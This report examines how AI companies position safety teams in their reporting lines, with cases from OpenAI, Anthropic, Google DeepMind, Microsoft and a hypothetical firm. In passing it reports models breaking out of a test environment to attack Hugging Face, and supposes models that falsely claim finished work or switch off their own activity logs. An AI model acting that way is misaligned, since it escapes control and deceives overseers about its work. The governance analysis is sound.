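The best recent evidence for relying on the chief executive comes from Anthropic. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A safety head could recommend such a pause, but few people below the chief executive could impose it on research, product and sales at once.

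The pause also went against strong commercial pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, and that its central business plan was to use AI to build better AI. About a month later, Amodei held back new models. A chief executive who is convinced of a danger can evidently act on it quickly, even with a share sale approaching.

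He still may not act on every danger his safety staff see. Twelve days before the pause, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicized a statement accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A company that delays general release can still train such a model or use it internally. An RSO who thought internal use was the greater risk would still have to convince the chief executive, whose business plan depends on that use.

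Amodei, himself a chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A safety head who reports to the chief executive relies on the chief executive's willingness to do so. This reporting line is most useful when the chief executive already takes the risk seriously and the obstacle is another division, such as a product team that wants to keep its launch date. If the pressure comes from the chief executive, as the former xAI employees allege, the line is least useful because the safety head has to raise her concern with the person causing it.

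A chief executive's attention is therefore the best protection for safety work in a particular dispute, but not over many years. Altman could end his direct oversight with a message to staff. Amodei could not abolish the RSO's post that way without breaking Anthropic's policy, because the board has to approve changes to that policy. But he could stop listening to the RSO without breaking any written rule.

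A safety head who is offered a reporting line to the chief executive should ask what will happen when he is too busy to meet her. At Dunmore, he might spend six months raising money and ask the research chief to take his weekly meeting with her. She would still report to him on the organization chart, but she would again be taking her objections to the person whose models she tests. She could ask, ideally before she accepts the job, for a written rule that only the chief executive or a named deputy from outside research and product may hear her objections.

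## Placing safety under the research chief

If the safety head reports to the research chief, safety staff work beside the teams that train the company's models, and the research chief is responsible for both the models and the tests on them. OpenAI has used this arrangement since March 2026 and went further in July by merging its safety and research teams. Its leaders argue that safety staff can do more good during a model's training than after it. According to The Next Web, critics say such a team has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

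### What safety staff gain from working beside the model builders

The main advantage is that safety staff learn of research plans early. Suppose Dunmore's research division decides to train its next model to work for days without supervision. Testers in that division hear of the plan at a weekly meeting and have four months to write tests for it. Testers in the legal department might not hear of it until the product team sets a launch date three weeks away, and would then have to use tests designed for a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

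OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, then used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment. It explained that a persistent model can solve harder problems but also has more chances to do something nobody wanted. A safety team that waited for the finished model would have run the old tests and probably found little wrong.

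This is good evidence for early access, but early access doesn't require a shared boss. Dunmore's chief executive could order the research division to give the testers every new model within a week of its first training run, whoever the testers reported to. But such a rule would cover only what its author thought of. Testers who eat lunch with the engineers also hear about abandoned experiments and odd results that no rule requires anyone to send them.

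Nor does working nearby guarantee that anyone sees a problem in time. In 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. (TNW is short for The Next Web.)

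Safety staff in research can change a model as well as report on it. If Dunmore's testers find that a model claims to have finished tasks it abandoned, they can ask the engineer at the next desk whether training rewarded the model for sounding finished. If it did, she can correct the reward before the next run, whereas a team in another division would send a report and wait.

This help is a particular problem for testers, because once they have helped correct a model, they are partly judging their own work. Engineers who know the tests well may also train the model to pass them without removing the fault. Dunmore could limit the damage by keeping some tests secret from everyone who trains models and leaving the final judgment to testers who had no part in the correction.

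Sharing tools also saves time and money. Tests for dangerous abilities need the same kind of chips as training and much of the same software, which a separate team might have to build for itself. Divisions can share software without sharing a superior. But if the software breaks while a training run and a safety test both need it, under this arrangement the research chief decides which one the engineers get running again first.

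### When a finding would delay a launch

A research chief usually succeeds by producing more capable models on schedule. The main danger for safety work is that the chief will accept a finding in full but still give it too little weight, rather than hide it. This can happen because many findings leave room for argument about how serious they are.

Suppose that, ten days before a launch, Dunmore's testers find that the new model gives a false account of its own work in 2 of 50 long tasks. That is 4%, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.5% or as high as 14%. Three more weeks of testing would narrow the range. The research chief could call 4% tolerable for a first release and promise to continue the tests afterward, or could decide to wait. Because the evidence makes both choices equally reasonable, the research chief's stake in the launch date may determine the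 decision.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that every executive, including the chief executive, has a stake in the date, and that a research chief at least understands what the 4% means. The research chief will also have to repair the model if it fails in public. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects the chief executive to be neutral. But the chief executive also hears from lawyers, security staff and the people who deal with customers, some of whom may have their own reasons to wait. If the research chief settles the question inside the division, none of them hears about it.

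OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how little outsiders can tell about such decisions. The company launched the model in the same week that news of the merger came out. According to Zeff, who covered the merger for Wired, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. The safety staff may have wanted more time, or they may have agreed that the safeguards were good enough. A director who wanted to know could ask when the finding reached each manager above the testers and what each of them decided.

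A company can also bring in assessors who don't report to anyone in research. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had started doing this with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. This answers part of the objection, because a research chief doesn't control an outside assessor's promotion. However, each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, and employees who report to research still have to deal with problems outside it.

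The evidence on how freely those employees can object is mixed. OpenAI dismissed three of its safety and alignment staff in the fall of 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to the company's oversight bodies that they had previously been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. This favors integration, since they had presumably worked under the merged structure for some months. But they wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

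Balesni's case is the most relevant to reporting lines. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. By the three authors' account, he checked in with his managers throughout and understood that senior people supported the work. If so, his superiors' knowledge of the work did little to protect him. The authors have an obvious interest in how readers see their dismissal. They also worried that OpenAI would use it as a reason to end its work with METR, but METR became one of the four assessors in November.

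### OpenAI's merger of July 2026

Before the merger, OpenAI's safety teams had been reporting to Mark Chen, its research chief, since March. Johannes Heidecke, who joined as a safety analyst in 2021, had led safety systems since 2024. His responsibilities in that role included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Mia Glaese was a vice-president of research and head of alignment.

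Chen then told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Heidecke told colleagues that he was leaving, and Wired published the news on July 10. Zeff reported that the departure followed the reorganization, but the timing doesn't establish that the reorganization caused it.

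Chen gave two reasons for the change. In the memo, he wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The first reason is partly sound. If a company releases a model every month, its safety staff can't wait until training ends and then test for six weeks. But Chen took the pace as given, although his own organization helps to set it. Sometimes a safety head needs to argue that releases are too frequent. A superior who sees a coordination problem will probably ask her for faster tests before he considers fewer releases.

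Chen's second reason concerns influence. An earlier role in a launch decision is valuable, but nothing Wired quoted from Chen gave the safety teams the authority to delay a launch, without which they could be overruled even if they attended every meeting.

The merger also added a manager between the safety head and the chief executive. Glaese reports to Chen, according to AI Datum Point, a little-known newsletter. Chen announced the change himself, which is consistent with that claim. The table assumes that Heidecke's direct manager was first Altman and then Chen, as press accounts imply, and that Chen reports to Altman.

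| Period in 2026 | Safety head | Immediate superior | Managers between the safety head and Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 24 | Heidecke | Altman | None |
| March 24 to July | Heidecke | Chen | One (Chen) |
| From July | Jain | Glaese | Two (Glaese and Chen) |

The extra manager does not necessarily weaken safety. Glaese came from alignment, so she can probably follow a technical objection better than most executives and has more time for it than Altman had. But her new title makes her responsible for both safety and research. If a safety test conflicts with a research deadline, she may have to weigh them against each other before Chen hears of either. Two managers would once have argued out that disagreement, but now she can settle it alone.

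In August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization. That month an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". She may have got the job permanently, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title. As of early December 2026, the latest publicly known reporting line still ran from Jain through Glaese to Chen.

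### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. On August 18 a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published the denial, though the two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest.

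| Question | Financial Times, as other outlets retold it | OpenAI's spokesperson | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work on catastrophic risks continue? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Do senior staff each lead one area of risk? | Yes, including biological and cyber risk | Yes: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | Agreed |
| Who supervises those leaders? | Not covered in the retellings | Jain | Stated only by OpenAI |
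| Do they work in teams that already existed? | Yes | Not addressed in the quoted statement | Not denied |
| Does the Preparedness team still exist? | No | Yes | Contested |

Many outlets carried the claim, but they count as one source because TNW, CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* and The Verge's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* all retold the Financial Times report. Retelling can also introduce mistakes. CTech called Denise Dresser, who was leaving OpenAI, the company's chief financial officer, but Axios called her its chief revenue officer. CTech also listed the Mission Alignment team as one of Preparedness's predecessors, although OpenAI created it about ten months later. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

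The denial flatly states that the team exists, then describes leaders for three areas who report to Jain. That description could fit either a single team or three separate groups with a common superior. The quoted statement doesn't identify a head of Preparedness. The previous head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company but now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to TNW, which called this a narrower brief.

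OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended a restructuring by saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. His statement strongly suggests that something changed in July, but he may have been talking about the wider merger, so it doesn't prove that Preparedness was gone.

The Financial Times probably described the new arrangement correctly, and the two sides seem to disagree about whether "disbanded" is a fair word for it. That disagreement doesn't affect the reporting line. If OpenAI's account is right, the person in charge of biological risk reports to Jain, and three managers (Jain, Glaese and Chen) stand between that person and Altman.

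The division by subject is more important than the name. A model might score just below the level of concern for both hacking and self-improvement. Two leaders could then each report an acceptable result, even though a model that can break into other computers and use them to improve itself is more dangerous than either result suggests. TNW wrote that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain may have it, but she also runs the rest of safety systems.

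There is also a case for the division. TNW pointed out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that moving the analysts next to the engineers lets them warn people who can act. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. The company could evidently still restrain itself after the reorganization. It has not said who made that decision, so it is unclear whether the decision came from the new structure or from people trained in the old one.

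### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind also keeps its safety researchers inside a research organization, but it has given them their own leader and structure. In an August 2024 summary of their work, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan described an AI Safety and Alignment organization led by Dragan. Its AGI Safety and Alignment team studied risks from future systems and tested models for dangerous capabilities. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) A separate team, Gemini Safety, did the safety training for the current Gemini models.

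This separation gives long-term research some protection. If a Gemini model behaves badly a week before launch, the urgent work falls first on Gemini Safety, and the people studying future systems can continue their research. The two groups still share a leader, who can move staff between them in a crisis. The summary listed Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, as the AGI team's executive sponsor, but it didn't identify Dragan's superior.

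In April 2025 Google DeepMind described two of its review councils, which brought in people from outside model development. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which recommended safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director of responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed research and projects against the company's AI principles. A finding could therefore reach Ibrahim, who did not run model development, without any change to the researchers' reporting line.

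The councils' power to act on a finding is less clear. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework listed both of them, along with a third council at Google, among the bodies that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. The company later removed those names, so outsiders can no longer use the framework to check whether anyone from outside the research organization has to agree to the response.

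Meta has published less about where safety belongs in its structure. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which the company created in 2025. In a memo that August, Wang divided the labs into four groups: training the largest models, longer-term research, products and applied research, and infrastructure. None of the four had safety as its main purpose.

Meta's February 2025 framework left decisions about its most capable models to a leadership team, which could demand more tests or safeguards before approving a release. A leadership team can make good decisions without an executive risk officer, but it depends on the model builders, or on reviewers who work with them, to learn what has gone wrong. Both companies' documents are from 2024 and 2025, so a buyer or regulator should ask for a current organization chart before relying on them.

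### Safety as a peer of model development or a part of it

Safety research can be a peer of model development, with its own leader of equal rank under the same superior, or a part of it, with the person who builds the models also directing the safety staff. The difference most clearly affects how the research agenda is set, and it can be large even if everyone involved cares about safety.

Suppose Dunmore has ten safety researchers, who together can do 120 weeks of work in a twelve-week quarter. Testing each new model takes 30 weeks of work. With three launches a quarter, the tests use 90 weeks and leave 30, so a study of deception that needs 60 weeks of work will take half a year. The research division then speeds up to four launches a quarter. The tests now take all 120 weeks and the study stops, although nobody has decided to cancel it.

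If safety is part of model development, the research chief may not notice this. The tests are a condition of each launch, but the study has no deadline and no customer. Chen's remark about shorter release cycles describes the same pressure at OpenAI. Integration can help staff test faster, but any time they save may go into the next launch.

If Dunmore's safety head is the research chief's peer, she can reserve 30 weeks for the study and offer the other 90 for tests. A research chief who wants a fourth launch must then lend engineers to test it or ask the chief executive to overrule the safety head. The chief executive may well choose the launch, but he has to choose it knowingly, and the safety head can tell him what the company won't learn as a result.

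A safety leader who is the research chief's peer can also waste her independence. Dunmore's safety researchers might spend half a year on a flaw in a training method that the research division abandoned in the first month, or produce a sound result that no engineer has any reason to use. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried to avoid this by keeping its long-term researchers in the same organization as the people doing safety training on Gemini.

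Dividing safety work by subject also sets an agenda. OpenAI's first rules for Preparedness covered persuasion as well as hacking, weapons and models acting on their own, according to Obsolete. Persuasion is not among the three areas the spokesperson listed in August 2026. An employee who wanted to study it would have to convince one of the three leaders to take it on, or go to Jain.

A director can test for this problem by asking how much of the safety staff's time over the past two quarters went to work that no launch required. If the answer is close to zero, the release schedule determines what they work on, whatever the safety head's title.

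## Placing safety under product, legal or policy leadership

Safety staff who work outside research often report to the head of product, the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) or the executive in charge of public policy. In all three cases they do not answer to the head of research, but each of these executives has different goals, which affect how the company describes problems and how seriously it takes them.

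Suppose Dunmore tests a new version of its chatbot on 200,000 users. In one week, 60 of them (0.03%) tell it that strangers are sending them messages through the television, and the chatbot agrees and helps them look for more. The full launch is in two weeks, and at the same rate it would affect about 600 of Dunmore's two million weekly users each week. The new version is also warmer and more agreeable than the old one, and people who try it come back 5% more often.

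### Under the head of product

If the safety head reports to the head of product, her safeguards engineers will probably find the problem first, perhaps within days, because they read samples of flagged conversations. They can also act in the same week, without a new training run, by changing the chatbot's standing instructions, adding a filter for signs of delusion or switching off its memory of earlier conversations.

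The engineers would probably record this as a defect, "excessive agreement, 0.03% of users". The head of product then ranks it against other defects. A payment fault that affects 2% of users is more than sixty times as common. But a ranking by frequency doesn't reflect that the payment fault takes ten minutes of a user's time, while excessive agreement may lead to him losing his job.

The head of product also weighs the finding against the launch, and the company judges him by users, revenue and launch dates. He has some reason to be careful, since a scandal could drive away more users than a delay. But this defect may improve his figures. A user whose delusion the chatbot supports may talk to it for hours, and the agreeable manner that causes the harm probably explains part of the 5% rise. Making the chatbot less agreeable would lower the return rate, so he can postpone that fix and approve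 all the others.

Dunmore's chief executive could make part of his bonus depend on the rate of such conversations. This would help with delusions, but not with a harm that nobody has measured yet. Research on future models also fits poorly under product leadership, because it gives the head of product nothing to launch.

### Under the general counsel

At Dunmore, trust and safety already reports to the head of legal affairs. If the head of safety does too, the first sign of trouble the lawyers see may be a letter from a user's sister, which the support desk forwards to trust and safety. They could learn of the problem weeks after the engineers do, unless they have arranged access to the conversation records.

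Lawyers would describe the harm as a foreseeable risk of psychological injury. The general counsel has no launch target and can make a powerful argument to the chief executive. Dunmore now knows about the harm, so an injured user's lawyer could ask in court why it launched anyway. A product manager who dismisses a figure of 0.03% may take that argument seriously. The general counsel also knows what the company has promised regulators and can insist that it keep those promises before a release.

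However, if knowledge creates liability, a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody study the question closely, and may keep any findings confidential. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A court could still demand the 60 conversations. A frank memo about their cause might stay with four or five people and never reach the engineer who trains the next model.

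In September 2025, TechCrunch reported on allegations that current and former Meta employees had made to Congress about the company's research on children's safety. They alleged that after an earlier leak, Meta suggested that researchers studying sensitive topics either involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or write about their findings more vaguely. Meta disputed the employees' overall account.

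Legal leadership can also narrow the safety agenda. A general counsel might have to cut either a project on sixty deluded users or a study of whether next year's models will deceive their developers. The counsel has a professional reason to keep the first project, because those users could sue the company. Companies have faced a similar conflict over compliance officers who report to the general counsel.

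### Under policy or public affairs

If safety reports to policy, the first warning of a problem may come from outside the company. Dunmore's head of policy talks to legislators, academics and charities, and a psychiatrist who knows her might call about three patients who think the chatbot has confirmed their fears. The psychiatrist can probably judge better than an engineer whether the chatbot is comforting a patient or encouraging a delusion. But by the time she calls, her patients have already been harmed, and the policy staff may not have access to the conversations that would show how common the problem is.

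A policy team would probably describe the problem as growing public concern about vulnerable users. That description is more likely to lead to a public response, such as a statement or a research grant, than to a change to the model. The head of policy can't order that change. She has to persuade the head of product or the research chief, or go to the chief executive, and argue that the bad press she forecasts outweighs a 5% rise in return visits.

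She may also have a conflict of interest. If she is lobbying against a bill on chatbots, the finding is evidence for the bill. She has the most influence through the company's published commitments, which her staff often help to write. If Dunmore's safety framework promised tests for this kind of harm before every release, SB 53 would require the company to run them, whatever the head of product preferred.

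### Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft combines these placements. Its Office of Responsible AI, under chief responsible AI officer Natasha Crampton, writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive products. Product and engineering staff do most of the work of applying the rules.

In a memo to the corporate, external and legal affairs staff he led as Microsoft's president, Smith (2021) moved the company's responsible AI team into a group for privacy and regulatory affairs. Julie Brill, the chief privacy officer, ran that group and reported to him. Lawyers and policy staff would work with regulators and coordinate across the company, while engineers took "direct responsibility for huge amounts of work".

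According to GeekWire, the office joined a new Trusted Technology Group under Teresa Hutson in March 2025, along with the privacy, safety and regulatory staff and a group working on fundamental rights. Hutson and Brill had both reported to Smith in 2021, so the new group probably remained in his part of the company.

| Group | Main work | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Responsible AI | Writes the Responsible AI Standard and reviews sensitive uses | Trusted Technology Group |
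| Responsible AI product staff | Make Microsoft's AI products safe and secure | Product and engineering |
| Responsible AI champions | Help colleagues apply the Standard and review their assessments | Inside each product group |
| AI Red Team | Attacks high-risk models and products to find faults | Central, independent of product teams |
| Responsible AI Council | Oversees the program every quarter | Led by Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer |

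Sarah Bird, whom Masters of Scale introduced as chief product officer of responsible AI, is Crampton's nearest counterpart on the product side. The two sides describe risk differently. A Microsoft article on building AI products quotes the view that safety issues are "a measure of quality", while the central risk catalog in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) covers "legal and policy risks", although it includes psychosocial ones.

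Crampton's own reporting line is harder to establish. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a page about the company's internal AI projects, describes the office as one that "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". The transparency report describes a weaker connection, in which responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board's environmental, social and public policy committee. Both could be accurate if the office reports primarily through the Trusted Technology Group and has a secondary reporting line to the committee. Neither description covers who sets Crampton's pay or who can remove her.

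Microsoft already has a rule that would apply to Dunmore's finding. A new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers chatbots that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalization. It requires techniques to prevent humanlike behavior and limits to help users avoid emotional entanglement. A risk of significant psychological injury also triggers a Sensitive Uses review by the Office of Responsible AI. The reviewer wouldn't have to convince anyone that 0.03% is worth discussing, because the company agreed on the category of risk before this launch was at stake.

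The reviews began in Aether, an internal advisory committee. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, says reviewers consider precedents before advising a product team. Precedents make it harder to bend a judgment to suit one launch. From 2019 to mid-2026, the program processed more than 1,900 submissions, over 450 of them in the last twelve months. Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in those twelve months. The reviews reach many products, but these figures don't include how often a reviewer changed or stopped one.

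The main weakness is that the office depends on product teams to discover and classify problems at the start of the process. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the independent AI Red Team attacks products that the company has designated high-risk, while the teams that build other products generally test those themselves. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software assigns its requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks on this step. Even so, a team that missed the delusions in its own tests might answer the questions honestly and still bypass the people most likely to find them.

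If product staff and the office disagree, the most sensitive cases go to Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team, according to a Microsoft training course current in 2024. Below that level, the council's two leaders have different interests. Smith runs legal and external affairs, while Scott is executive vice-president of AI. Under the EU Code's model arrangement, Smith would be better suited to monitoring risk and Scott to owning it. Scott's presence also makes engineers more likely to carry out the council's decisions, because their own senior executive helped to make them.

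### What changed at Microsoft in 2026

Crampton kept her post, and her job title was unchanged when she published an article on Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog on September 1, but the management around her changed. By the middle of the year, Jenny Lay-Flurrie headed the Trusted Technology Group, and Microsoft promoted her to corporate vice-president, as Stiffler reported in *Tech Moves* (2026). Mike Jackson, a lawyer who had led AI governance in Crampton's office, became chief digital safety officer in the same group, where his responsibilities include children's safety, according to GeekWire. He could be a useful ally in a case like Dunmore's, because he knows how the AI reviews work and is now responsible for some of the most vulnerable users.

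Smith's role also grew in September, when Microsoft moved its communications staff from marketing to him, according to *Internal memos* (Bishop, 2026). So he both helps decide what to do about a harmful chatbot and supervises the people who explain it to the public. This may make him quicker to admit a fault he has already heard about from reviewers, but it also gives him another reason to prefer a finding that is easy to explain.

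That same month, Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's MAI models, opened a public consultation on its own code of conduct for those models in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). If the code and the Responsible AI Standard differ on how far a chatbot may agree with a confused user, Microsoft will need to decide which one applies. Microsoft AI has the advantage of working on the training itself, whereas the Office of Responsible AI mostly reviews the results.

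### The end of the ethics and society team in 2023

Microsoft had another team close to its products, the ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles until Microsoft closed it in early 2023. Seven people lost their jobs in the closure, after most of the team's other members had moved elsewhere in the company, according to RCPmag's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). Crampton explained the closure by saying that specialists could do more good inside the user research and design teams.

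Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that a Microsoft vice-president had told the team that Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. At the time, Scott was already one of the two executives overseeing the Responsible AI Council.

The Office of Responsible AI, in the legal department, survived. One case can't prove that reporting to legal protects staff better than reporting to product, and the people who moved may have had more influence in their new teams. But a product division that wants to move faster can easily break up a safety team and call it integration. A director who hears this explanation should ask how many of the transferred staff still spend most of their time on safety a year later.

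### Trust and safety at OpenAI

When Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, chief technology officer Mira Murati temporarily took over the team. Her job covered research and product, so she could have ordered a change to either the model or the filters. She would also have had to weigh that change against the launches she was responsible for. Safety Systems, one of the teams that succeeded trust and safety, is now part of the research organization.

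The company also had a head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who left in August 2026 after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* counted her among a string of departing safety leaders. Axios also listed her with the safety staff who had left, but didn't say who she reported to. Her departure is therefore not evidence for or against any of these placements. Her title also doesn't show whether she could affect a launch, since a head of ethics might review products, advise on policy or do neither.

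### Google's moves in 2024

Google changed where its responsible AI staff sat twice in four months. Its Responsible Innovation team, which checked new projects against the company's AI principles, was part of global affairs, the division that handles legal matters and public policy. In January 2024, Wired reported that the team's leader, Jen Gennai, had left that role and that Google was transferring most of her staff to trust and safety. These reviewers gained colleagues who dealt with real misuse, but they stayed in global affairs, which also housed trust and safety.

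In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to be closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams would join the central trust and safety team, where the company was investing in more AI testing.

The April change divided the work roughly by stage. Staff at Google DeepMind could influence how a model learned to respond, and trust and safety could see what happened once people used it. Dealing with a chatbot that reinforced delusions would have required both groups. Complaints would have reached trust and safety first, but Google DeepMind, a different division under a different superior, would have decided whether to change the training.

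## Giving safety a line to the board

A company's board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him, so it can overrule him on a launch when nobody else inside the company can. But "a line to the board" can mean anything from the directors hiring the safety head and setting her pay to the directors receiving papers about her work that she has never seen.

### Four kinds of access

Suppose Dunmore's board sets up a safety committee of three directors that meets every quarter. The testers then find that a new coding agent switched off its own activity log in 7 of 300 long tasks. The chief executive blames a software fault and wants to launch, but the safety head suspects the agent was hiding its mistakes. Her options depend on her access to the committee.

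| Arrangement | Who decides her pay and removal | How the committee learns about the logs |
|---|---|---|
| She reports to the board | The committee | She tells the directors |
| She reports functionally to the board and administratively to the chief executive | The committee, or the chief executive with its consent | She tells the directors |
| She briefs the committee without management present | The chief executive | She tells the directors at the next private session |
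| The committee receives papers from management | The chief executive | Management decides whether to mention them |

A safety head who reports to the board has the strongest protection, because the chief executive can't dismiss her for pursuing the matter. But three directors with other jobs can't manage anyone day to day. If an engineer refuses to show her the agent's code, she needs an executive who can change his mind by the next morning. She may also lose her place at the meetings where executives plan launches.

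A functional line to the board avoids much of this isolation, because the chief executive still settles disputes over access. Some banks give their chief risk officers such a line. But the chief executive can also make the safety leader's job harder, for example by filling her team's time with routine tests.

Private briefings let a safety leader speak to the board, but they don't protect her from her superior. With the executives out of the room, a director can ask whether she would launch an AI agent, and she can openly disagree with her superior. He still writes her annual assessment, and if the directors question him the next day about what she told them, he will know she was the source.

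If the committee only receives papers from management, she gains almost nothing. The chief executive's staff might summarize her finding as "minor logging fault, under investigation" and sincerely believe it. The directors wouldn't think to question her, because they wouldn't know anyone disagreed.

Directors who can stop a launch may hear only management's account of it, and talking to the safety head every week doesn't necessarily let directors do more than give advice. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a great deal of formal power, but its published rules don't guarantee the company's safety head direct access to it.

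### How OpenAI's committee became independent

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, soon after co-founder Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike left the company. Leike had accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products", and Fortune (2024) suggested that this criticism might draw attention to chief executive Sam Altman, a member of the committee. The other directors on it were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman.

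At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task, according to OpenAI (2024), was to review the company's safety processes over 90 days. Five employees also had seats: the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This gave the safety leaders unusually close contact with directors, but they shared the committee with their chief executive and helped review processes they ran themselves.

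Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee that August. On September 16, after the review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee with Kolter as chair. It named D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as the other members. Fortune reported that Altman had left the committee. Together with the full board, the SSC could now delay a release until the company had addressed its safety concerns.

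The committee became independent of Altman and gained the power to delay a model. The announcement listed no employees as members, so the safety leaders apparently lost their seats. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations, and it would have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. OpenAI didn't explain who would choose those representatives or whether executives would attend.

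### The agreements with the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which has a public mission as well as shareholders. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments, many of which concern the SSC. The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit's board, not the company's.

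The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee oversight of safety and security processes in developing and deploying models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The power to halt a release is valuable because a safety head may find a danger that nobody foresaw when writing those thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests.

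How far these powers extend is unclear. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, pointed out that this document isn't public.

The committee's chair has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), he also receives everything the directors regularly receive and any further safety information they get. He therefore learns what management tells the directors, but if executives don't tell them about a failed test, he won't learn of it this way. Only the chair has this access, so the other members depend on him or on separate briefings.

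The provision on staff is potentially stronger. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the employees and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this provision to have a few testers check results for it. But the memorandum doesn't mention staff for the SSC specifically, and it sets no minimum. A tester on loan from the research division would also expect to return to the superior whose work she had been checking.

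California's memorandum doesn't cover who appoints, pays or removes the company's safety head, currently Saachi Jain, and it doesn't require private sessions with her. The committee can stop a model that worries her, but nothing in the memorandum would let it prevent her superiors from dismissing her.

### Christiano's appointment and the first year

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on September 9, 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He advises the US government's center for AI standards, where he will stay out of model evaluations and anything else related to OpenAI.

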